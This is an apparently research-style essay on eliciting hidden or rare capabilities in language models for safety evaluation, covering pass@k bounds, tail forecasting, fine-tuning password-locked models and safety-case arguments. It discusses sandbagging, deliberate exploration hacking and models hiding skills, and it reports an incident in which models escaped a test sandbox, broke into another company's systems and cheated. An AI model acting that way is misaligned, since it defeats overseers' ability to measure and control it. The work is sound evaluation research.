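More tasks can't make up for too few attempts at each, as Singh and Singh (2026) show in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. With n attempts per task, the success counts are enough to estimate the average across tasks of p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the averages of p², p³ and so on up to pⁿ. Coverage at k attempts depends on the averages up to p^k, so when k is larger than n, some of them can't be determined from the data. Adding tasks only makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise.

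Singh and Singh measured the problem on published records of 10,000 attempts per task. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, would leave about 3.1% of a set of 128 mathematics problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts at each. An evaluator who made 16 attempts per task, with enough tasks to eliminate sampling error, could place that share only between 0.003% and 7.6%. With 64 attempts per task, the range shrank to between 3.08% and 3.19%. When an evaluator uses n attempts per task to predict the results of k, the uncertainty usually comes from tasks with success rates between about 1/k and 1/n, which are too low to show up clearly in n attempts but high enough to matter in k. But Singh and Singh built examples with the same share of hard tasks in that band and very different ranges, so an evaluator can't determine the uncertainty from that share alone.

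### Extrapolating pass@k from a small budget

To forecast beyond the data, an evaluator has to assume something about how success rates vary across tasks. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the number of successes and attempts on each task, then compute pass@k from it. They also make each new attempt on the task with the fewest successes so far, since the hardest tasks determine pass@k at large k.

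Researchers used between about one and a hundred attempts per problem to predict coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, at up to 1,000 attempts. They checked the forecasts against 10,000 real attempts. The forecasts were more accurate than those from the older method of fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, which sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the problems. The researchers could not test precision for success rates below about one in 10,000, because they had only 10,000 attempts to compare against. The method also assumes that each attempt at a problem starts fresh with the same chance of success, so it does not apply to an agent that repairs its code after seeing an error.

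If the model has failed every attempt at every task, the method cannot give an informative forecast. The best-fitting curve puts every success rate at zero, so the forecast is zero for any k.

A few successes don't guarantee a good forecast either. Singh and Singh fitted beta distributions to counts from 64 attempts per task and predicted that Llama 3 70B would leave 4.3% of the 128 mathematics problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the observed figure was about 3.0%. For a dangerous capability, that error would understate the risk. On the easier GSM8K problems, they predicted 0.001%, but the observed figure was about 0.2%. The model solved one of the 127 problems in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and all the others more than 20% of the time, and no smooth curve fits one very hard task and many easy ones. Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce that pattern by making success more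 likely on most tasks and much rarer on a few, so evaluators should be particularly careful with such forecasts for a model trained with RLVR.

How an analyst treats tasks with no successes can also change the result. On 87 of 140 programming tasks in the same records, the model failed all 10,000 attempts. If the analyst takes its success rate on those tasks to be exactly zero, the estimated share of tasks unsolved after 1,000 attempts is 71.3%. A standard correction that adds half a success to each task lowers the estimate to 67.8%.

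### When attempts are not independent

The bound doesn't hold if the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, an evaluator samples at temperature zero, where the model produces essentially the same answer every time. A thousand such attempts provide little more evidence than one, and after one failure the upper bound on the success rate is 95%.

Using the same prompt for every attempt can have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose one wording in five leads the model to a method that works 5% of the time, and the other wordings never do. The success rate averaged over wordings is then 1%. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and makes 1,000 attempts has an 80% chance of seeing no success, and would then report an upper bound of 0.3%. That bound is valid for the chosen wording but far too low for the task as a whole. If the evaluator had spread the 1,000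 attempts evenly over 50 wordings, the chance of seeing no success would have been about 0.1%.

Wording can matter even more than this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to defeat the safety training. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, it rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most effective rewording. These figures measure how often a model complies, not how often it can do a hard task, but they still show that a thousand failures with one prompt may reveal little about the next prompt.

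When every attempt fails, evaluators can't estimate the correlation between attempts because the outcomes don't vary. It is safer to prevent correlation by varying the prompt, the worked examples and the starting state, and by clearing any notes the agent could carry over. Sometimes attempts will unavoidably share something important. If each one follows one of the same ten early plans, for example, it is more cautious to treat n as ten.

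### Forecasting from a few hundred queries to many thousands

A released model receives huge numbers of differently worded queries, and the one most likely to elicit a given behaviour may not appear in any test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how likely that query is to elicit the behaviour. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will usually look safe in a test that samples it once.

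Their forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which they justify by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models and by how well it fits their data. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If the Gumbel assumption holds, then among the highest scores, the share S of queries with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

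ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. The evaluator estimates the elicitation probability of each test query, fits the line to the ten highest scores, and extends it to the point where S equals 1/n. The score at that point, converted back into a probability, is the forecast for the most effective of n queries. Under this rule, −ln p for the most effective query shrinks as a power of n.

For example, suppose the line gives a probability p of one in a million for the most effective of 100 queries and one in 100,000 for the most effective of 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 11.5, or five-sixths of its value, and it shrinks by the same ratio with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the most effective query is therefore about 0.007% among 10,000 queries, 0.03% among 100,000 and 0.13% among a million.

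For the main test, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, for two released Claude models and, separately, their base models. Their Gumbel method was accurate to within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, making a model look safer than it is, 72% of the time, against 34% for the Gumbel method.

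Those tests measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, so the same information in different words did not count. That probability can be calculated without sampling. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, though these forecasts extended no further than 10,000 queries. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

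The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it doesn't cover an attacker who studies the model's answers and adapts. The test set must also be large enough for its ten highest scores to reflect the extreme tail. The method can't extrapolate from a test with no successes, because an estimated probability of zero has no finite score. When fewer than ten queries about a topic produced any success in 100 answers, Jones and colleagues increased the number of answers to 500.

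Forecasting across queries also measures something different from pass@k. Each new query is another chance to find an unusually effective wording, whereas repeating the same task leaves p unchanged. The Gumbel method therefore suits a threat from many users who word their requests differently, and pass@k suits one person who keeps running the same prompt. A determined attacker would both vary the wording and rerun the prompts. An evaluator could treat many wordings of one hacking task as the queries and forecast the success rate of the best wording, provided that at least ten of them had produced a success.

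### Estimating a rate that sampling would miss

An evaluator who has the model's weights can sometimes estimate a very low success rate before the model has produced any successes. In importance sampling, a second model that succeeds more often writes the answers. The evaluator scores each success as the tested model's probability of writing that answer divided by the second model's, scores each failure as zero, and averages the scores. In Angell and colleagues' tests on harmful answers, flattery and invented facts, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

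A model's success rate can be estimated by sampling from a second model that succeeds more often, then weighting each sample by how likely the tested model is to produce it relative to the second model. The study that described this method did not test it on difficult tasks, but narrowing suggests an obvious second model, which is the base model or an earlier checkpoint that still finds the solution. The main obstacle is length, because small differences between the two models' probabilities multiply over thousands of tokens, and a few samples can end up with nearly all the weight. The estimate will then usually be too low, and it will be zero if the second model never succeeds either.

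For a task with essentially one correct text, the evaluator can calculate much of the probability of success directly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) does this for passages that a model has memorised. In one case, it established that the model would produce a near-copy at least 1% of the time, using about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation found no near-copies. The method won't work for most programs, because they have too many correct versions. If a model gives each token of one 1,000-token program a probability of 90%, it will write that exact text about once in 10^46 attempts, even if it often writes an equivalent program.

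Other methods search for unusual prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates sampling on inputs where a model is likely to fail, and estimates failure rates of 0.01% to 0.1% to within about 1% of their value. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reach a rare event through a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts pass a first threshold, 10% of those pass a second and 10% of those pass a third, the rare event has a probability of 0.1%. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to measure how often prompts cause extremely long answers. A capability test could use levels of partial progress as thresholds, but only if the rare solution develops from common partial ones. If the solution needs an unusual choice at the start, the thresholds will lead the search towards the wrong approach.

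### A bound covers one version in one set-up

All these bounds allow only for chance, and other errors can be large. In an OpenAI evaluation reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model to predict how often it would misbehave. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, the model would use a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. After release the rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real product. Replaying more conversations in the same environment would not have corrected that part of the error.

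The same applies to a hacking test run with a low temperature, a restrictive top-p setting or too small a token limit, because an attacker who has the model's weights can change all three.

Narrowing also makes the choice of checkpoint important. On the programming task that Cheng and colleagues' model lost the ability to solve during training, the trained version failed all 1,024 attempts, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at 0.29%. The base model's success rate was more than 100 times higher, so the bound, though correct for the trained version, would have been badly wrong for the base model.

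A developer therefore can't apply a bound from one checkpoint to the next, even if the two share most of their training. A low success rate in the release model also doesn't limit what the same weights could do after further training.

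## Training the model to recover capabilities that sampling misses

Training a model is the most direct way to find out what it could do after further training. Training can make a rare success common, and so much cheaper to find by sampling. If it raises the success rate on a long hacking task from 0.01% to 10%, for example, the cost of sampling enough for a 95% chance of seeing a success falls from $300,000 to about $290. Training also imitates what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what anyone could do with public ones.

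Evaluators can train the model with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a solution that the model would never have sampled, but someone has to supply worked solutions. Reinforcement learning needs only a reliable way to grade answers, but it can't reinforce a solution until the model has sampled it.

Where good demonstrations exist, fine-tuning on them can raise scores far more than reinforcement learning does. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), a model scored 21.7% on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. Thirty steps of reinforcement learning alone raised that to 24.9%. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised it to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning afterwards added another 1.8 points. These are single-attempt scores, so they don't show how training affected solutions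 that the model rarely samples.

### Why the starting checkpoint matters

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so the results depend on how often the starting model succeeds. With groups of eight, a model that succeeds 1% of the time produces at least one success in 7.7% of groups. If narrowing has cut the success rate to 0.01%, only 0.08% of groups contain one.

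Suppose an evaluator trains on the task for 100 rounds, with one group in each. A model with a 1% success rate will almost certainly succeed somewhere in those 800 attempts, and training can build on that. A model with a 0.01% rate has a 92% chance of failing all 800, and then the task contributes nothing. It would need groups of about 800 to see successes as often as the other model does with groups of eight. Reinforcement learning from a narrowed model can therefore fail for lack of successes, with no intent on the model's part. (A model might also explore poorly on purpose so that training fails, a possibility that Jang, Falck and colleagues examined in *Exploration Hacking* (2026).)

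*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a toy task in which an agent has to enter a passcode by pressing coloured buttons. When the passcode was green-blue-red, the starting model got it right on 60% of attempts, and GRPO raised that to 100% within eight updates. When the passcode was red-red-green, groups of 256 attempts contained no success and the model learned nothing. A person would eventually find the passcode by crossing off each sequence that failed, but GRPO does not record which sequences have been tried.

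A single success is also a weak basis for learning. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that when only one attempt in a group succeeds, the update depends on that one example and is noisy.

Before training, the evaluator should measure pass@k at large k for each possible starting checkpoint. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this predicts the results of reinforcement learning better than a checkpoint's score after supervised fine-tuning. A score of zero from a single attempt at temperature zero is particularly misleading. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), a web agent never drew a line when it always took its most likely action, but succeeded more than half the time under random sampling. On ten tasks where random sampling did better, GRPO raised the agent's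 score by 12 to 22 points in five of six runs.

An earlier checkpoint isn't always a better starting point for reinforcement learning. *PEARL* (2026), a study of turning word problems into optimisation models, found reinforcement learning unstable on Qwen3-8B-Base and suggests supervised fine-tuning first to teach the model the required format. Instruction tuning doesn't guarantee a good start either. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an instruction-tuned Llama model had to describe business processes in an unfamiliar format, and all its samples were so poor that comparing them provided little training signal. Supervised fine-tuning on the format beforehand solved the problem.

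If the evaluator has a correct solution but the model never finds one, the evaluator can also train the model by giving it the start of the solution and letting it finish. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of this start to keep the success rate near a chosen target, which let the model learn from many tasks where it had previously had no successes. The evaluator must still run the final test without this help.

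### Models trained to hide a skill

Researchers have mostly tested fine-tuning as an elicitation method on models they had trained to hide a skill. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

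On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Training on one branch of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, and training on easy problems recovered performance on hard ones.

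The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own hidden level, however many examples they saw. This is a problem when testing a model that may be more capable than the people or models available to write demonstrations.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and criticising code, as long as the weak behaviour was good enough to produce some correct answers. It worked less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at the subject. It failed completely when the locked model's visible behaviour was a fixed random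 distribution over tokens. As in the GRPO calculation, these failures occur because the model never samples a success.

In 2025, another group made the hidden skill harder to recover by adding circuit-breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce unwanted output. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, prompting still recovered the hidden knowledge, and combining techniques helped. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity as it runs, was ineffective. On programming tasks, only further training (fine-tuning) recovered the skill. The group recommended fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access to do it.

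Deliberate hiding is an imperfect stand-in for narrowing. The researchers trained each locked model to perform well with the password, so the skill was intact and the password controlled access to all of it. That may be why one demonstration could restore performance on thousands of problems. Narrowing can affect separate solutions to separate tasks, so a demonstration for one task may do nothing for the next. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real models might explore too little for reinforcement learning to work as well as it did in their experiments. They suggest a closer test, which would hide a behaviour that the base model produces only occasionally. Password locking may also be easier to overcome than other deliberate hiding, since *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that capabilities could be harder to elicit from models that underperform because of their own goals.

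When narrowing has made a solution rare, an evaluator who has an earlier checkpoint can use it to write the demonstrations. If the base model succeeds at a short programming task 1% of the time, 1,000 attempts will yield about ten correct programs for $200, at the earlier estimate of 20 cents per attempt. A trained model with a 0.01% success rate would need about 100,000 attempts, costing $20,000, to produce ten. The evaluator could train the late helpful-only model on the base model's successes, then use reinforcement learning to make the solution reliable. None of these studies tested that procedure on a solution lost through narrowing, so a developer would have to try it on harmless tasks first.

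### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

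The researchers started from a near-final checkpoint that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and gave it more, using the same software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they taught it to search the web and trained it on a mixture of expert and synthetic data, including laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges and set aside the professional-level ones for the final test.

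The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The model then scored one point higher than a helpful-only version of o3 on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model with web access. OpenAI also compared it with two other open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but gave none of these models the same training. The comparison therefore probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to the risk from open models.

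The cybersecurity training had little effect. OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each professional challenge and reported pass@12. The score rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed three points below o3's. In five simulated network attacks, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to biological risk but did not substantially advance what was possible. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

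The results don't rule out rare successes. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each simulated attack, and 30 failures put the upper bound on the success rate at 9.5% per attempt. At that rate, a model would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. For the professional challenges, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores at smaller numbers of attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%. Their formula assumes that coverage eventually reaches 100%, so the real number could be much larger, or the model might never reach 75%. They note that this many attempts may be feasible for someone privately searching open-source code for bugs.

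Starting from a near-final checkpoint was reasonable, because an attacker would start from the released weights. But that choice makes the small gain in cybersecurity hard to interpret. The model may have had little hidden ability left to bring out. Wallace and colleagues favour that explanation, because most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and abandoning promising approaches too early. Another possibility is that earlier reinforcement learning had made some solutions too rare for further reinforcement learning to find.

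The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor to o3. This didn't help either, even though demonstrations remove the need for the model to find a success by itself, which is some evidence against narrowing. But those solutions came only from school-level and uncategorised challenges, so they may not have included the unusual approaches that the professional ones require. Sampling the gpt-oss base model on the professional challenges would have been a better check.

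### One training recipe, two starting points

A cybersecurity study from IBM shows how much the starting model can affect the results of supervised fine-tuning. Levi, Ohayon and colleagues trained models to help defenders investigate threats (*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, 2026). In a small side experiment, they applied the same training recipe to Qwen3-8B-Base and to Qwen3-8B, the version Alibaba had already post-trained.

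| Model | Threat-intelligence questions | Tracing bugs to their causes | General security questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 63.1% | 63.3% | 56.2% | 60.9% |
| Recipe applied to Qwen3-8B | 68.9% | 65.1% | 65.4% | 66.5% |
| Recipe applied to Qwen3-8B-Base | 75.2% | 86.0% | 66.9% | 76.0% |

The gap was largest, at 21 points, on the task of matching a reported vulnerability to the type of software weakness that caused it. An evaluator who fine-tuned only the post-trained model would have estimated the model's potential at about 66%, although anyone can download the base weights and fine-tune them to reach 76%. If a developer publishes both versions, the evaluator should therefore train both.

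The experiment doesn't show that narrowing caused the difference. Levi and colleagues measured accuracy at temperature zero, not coverage. The two starting points also differ by all of Alibaba's post-training, not just its reinforcement learning. And because Levi and colleagues trained all their main Qwen models from base versions, their recipe may suit base models better. Testing a second recipe, tuned for the post-trained model, would help settle this.

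### Training that preserves coverage

An evaluator's own training can narrow the model too. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), 20 steps of GRPO lowered one model's pass@8 on 89 command-line tasks from 46.1% to 39.3%. The score held steady for another version of the model, which had received extra training before instruction tuning. The drop is only six tasks in a single run, so it could be chance. Still, an evaluator should test the model before, during and after training, and count a task as solved if any checkpoint solves it.

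Some researchers blame supervised fine-tuning for the narrowing. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) built a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) to checkpoints from different points in its pretraining. On school-level mathematics, reinforcement learning directly after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

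This is hard to reconcile with the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found in models that went straight from pretraining to GRPO. The number of attempts may explain part of the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, while some of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested needed hundreds of attempts to overtake their trained versions. Bansal's models were also much weaker to begin with, so there was more that training could add and less that it could remove.

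In the same study, supervised fine-tuning on about 23 different solutions per problem gave better coverage than reinforcement learning, so it's useful for evaluators to collect several approaches to each task. Averaging the updates from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at every step gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one demonstration per problem, but its pass@1 was lower.

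A bigger departure is to change how the model explores. Evolution strategies make many copies of a model, add small random changes to each copy's weights, and score the copies on the task. They then move the original weights towards the changes that scored well. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with GRPO using about the same amount of computation. The table gives average pass@1 and then pass@32, in per cent.

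| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

The models in the top three rows were trained on school-level mathematics and tested on six varied benchmarks. The DeepSeek model was trained on harder mathematics and tested on four mathematics benchmarks. Evolution strategies gave the highest pass@32 in every row, while GRPO gave the highest pass@1. Applying one method after the other did not reliably combine their strengths. On the Llama model, evolution strategies followed by GRPO gave a pass@32 of 76.5%, lower than GRPO alone.

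These gaps are small, and evolution strategies lowered the largest model's pass@1. Ba and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, which would reveal a solution with a 0.2% success rate only 6% of the time, so the results provide little evidence about boundary tasks. Evolution strategies need successes too, because if every altered copy fails at a task, the copies all score the same and the task gives training no signal. The method is a reasonable addition to an evaluator's tools, but it isn't yet a proven way to recover lost solutions.

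### Whether training reveals a skill or teaches it

When a model succeeds after fine-tuning, a developer might object that the evaluator taught it the capability. The objection is fair when the evaluator has supplied the solution. If the training data includes a working exploit for a particular bug, a model that later reproduces the exploit has shown only that it can memorise.

An evaluator can check for memorisation by testing the model on held-out tasks, which are kept out of training. Suppose training raises the success rate on 200 training tasks from 5% to 80%. If the rate on 50 held-out tasks rises only from 5% to 8%, the model mostly learned the answers. If it rises to 60%, the model has gained something that works on new problems. For this check to work, the evaluator should exclude close variants of the training tasks from the held-out set and stop the model from looking up solutions.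 Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained solutions to their hacking challenges, and dropped validation challenges that overlapped with their other sets.

An evaluator can't tell from a high held-out score alone whether training revealed a general skill or taught one. If reinforcement learning has narrowed the model, an earlier checkpoint can provide evidence. The evaluator can hold out tasks that the base model solved but the release model fails, then train the release model on other tasks. If the release model then solves the held-out tasks, training has probably revealed an ability that survived in the weights, because the base model already had it.

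Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from on physics and mathematics problems. Most of the gain came from finishing within the token limit and getting answers right more often. The trained models rarely solved problems that the starting models had failed eight times. On physics problems that only the trained model had solved, nine of ten apparently new reasoning steps in a random sample also appeared in the starting model's attempts.

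Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure how much a model absorbs from supervised fine-tuning. They point out that accuracy can't separate revealing from teaching, because a hidden skill and a missing one can start from the same score and both improve with training. Their measure uses the model's loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer given the model's predictions. With n training examples,

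EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average loss on held-out examples.

Suppose the loss starts at 2 bits per example and ends at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. If it drops to its final level after ten examples, the model has absorbed about 15 bits. If it falls steadily over all 1,000, the model has absorbed about 750 bits. The final scores could be identical, but the fast drop looks much more like training revealing a hidden skill. Learning the answer format can also cause a fast early drop. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure on toy problems and didn't set a cut-off between revealing a skill and teaching one.

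For many threats, whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it matters less than what the fine-tuning required. An attacker who has the model's weights can fine-tune them too, and can use the skill either way. The evaluator should ask whether that attacker could obtain the same data, computing power and expertise. Almost anyone could copy ten demonstrations from a public website, but a private collection of expert laboratory data may be out of reach. A user who can only send prompts to the released model can't fine-tune it, so the score after fine-tuning may greatly overstate the danger from that user.

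## Stating the result in a safety case

A developer who uses these test results in a release decision has to say what the results are meant to prove. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give an inability argument for cyberattacks, which is meant to hold even without safeguards. They split the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into narrower claims, until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. They also list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

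### From the broad claim to the test score

Goemans and colleagues first separate familiar kinds of attack from new ones. A developer can't test for an attack nobody has thought of, so for new kinds it relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. For familiar kinds, the developer describes an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical person without security expertise wants to find or exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model would not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker.

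The rest of the argument connects that claim to a score. These are its main steps, with some ways in which each can fail:

| Step | What the developer claims | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails these capture-the-flag exercises can't help with the real attack | Evaluators chose exercises that the model does badly on, or an average hides a strength |
| Threshold | The chosen score separates the two tiers of attacker | People in the comparison experiment lacked a real attacker's time or motivation |
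| Set-up | The tests cover the ways in which the attacker could use the model | The attacker builds an agent that nobody tested |
| Result | The model scored below the threshold | Evaluators made a mistake in running or reading the test |
| Elicitation | The evaluators brought out as much ability as the attacker could | Weak effort, sandbagging, or an attacker with better data or secret methods |

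Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the five claims, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 59%. If the possibility of narrowing lowers confidence in the last claim to 60%, the chance falls to 39%.

### Where narrowing enters the argument

Goemans and colleagues attribute under-elicitation to two causes, sandbagging and a lack of rigour by the evaluators, which they call prosaic under-elicitation. They assume that these are all the key causes, and acknowledge that they offer no evidence for this assumption (claim C8.x in the template).

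Narrowing doesn't fit well under either heading. The model isn't holding back on purpose, and evaluators can follow the template's advice on rigour and still miss the lost solution. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work gains little. But if a model solves a task on 0.01% of attempts, its failures look genuine and another hundred attempts would almost certainly fail too, so the evaluators would conclude that they had done enough and stop.

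A developer could stretch the prosaic heading to include too few attempts or the wrong checkpoint, but it would be clearer to add a third claim, that the attacker could not recover any solution that reinforcement learning has made rare. The developer would then need separate evidence for this claim and couldn't just reuse the evidence against sandbagging. For example, Goemans and colleagues suggest checking that ability grows smoothly across a family of models, since a model would probably need a sudden jump in ability to resist fine-tuning. A narrowed model can easily pass that check, because its average score may rise smoothly while it loses rare solutions.

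Narrowing also weakens an earlier step in the template, which directs developers to the easiest attacks on the assumption that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But models improve unevenly, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A model might therefore fail at an easy attack because training removed the one method that works, yet succeed at a harder one.

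### What a person could extract and what the model might do alone

An analysis of elicitation posted on an AI alignment forum distinguishes two kinds that a safety case may need. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a person could get from the model by prompting it, building tools around it or training it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do by itself in deployment, where some input could trigger dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing. Both use a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as what it replaces, such as a team of experts in place of a terrorist.

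According to the post, judging the stand-in is fairly straightforward for human misuse. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. Narrowing complicates the comparison, because a lone attacker who makes 10,000 attempts may find a solution that the contractors missed in ten. The developer therefore has to compare the number of attempts, computing power and access to earlier checkpoints as well as skill.

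A model acting alone samples from its own policy, so a solution that training made rare usually stays rare. Narrowing matters less here, but a deployed model may run millions of times, and an unusual input could make the rare solution likely. Models also get opportunities that nobody planned, and a safety case limited to human attackers would not have covered an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes how, during an internal hacking test, OpenAI's models found a way out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

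### Whether prompting a helpful-only model is enough

The forum post also sets out an argument for testing a helpful-only model by prompting alone. This is convenient, because evaluators can use the same model to test many capabilities. The argument has three steps:

1. List the ways in which a model might underperform. The post's examples are sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating humans where another approach would work better.
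2. Show that helpful-only training removes most of them. This should work for any habit that also appears during that training. If a model avoids harmful tasks in general, it will avoid the few that developers include in training, and they can correct it.
3. Show that the rest are unlikely. Sandbagging could survive if the model did it only on the most important tests. The author proposes three reassuring signs: the model can't come up with sandbagging strategies, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, and it does worse on harder tasks in the usual way.

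The argument fails once narrowing is added to the list. In step 2, it isn't enough for the problem to appear during helpful-only training. Developers can train away a refusal by rewarding compliance, but they can't reward a solution that the model never samples, and the helpful-only model has usually lost the same solutions as the release model.

The signs in step 3 don't help either. A narrowed model has no strategy to reveal, its average score can stay on trend, and its failures on hard tasks look normal. Evaluators would see all three signs whether or not training had narrowed the model. (The first sign has also become weaker evidence against sandbagging. The author judged the models of the time incapable of sandbagging selectively, but newer ones often express suspicion that they are being tested.)

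A developer can repair the argument by comparing the helpful-only model's coverage with an earlier checkpoint's. If the helpful-only model solves everything the earlier checkpoint solves, prompting may be enough; otherwise the developer has to try further training.

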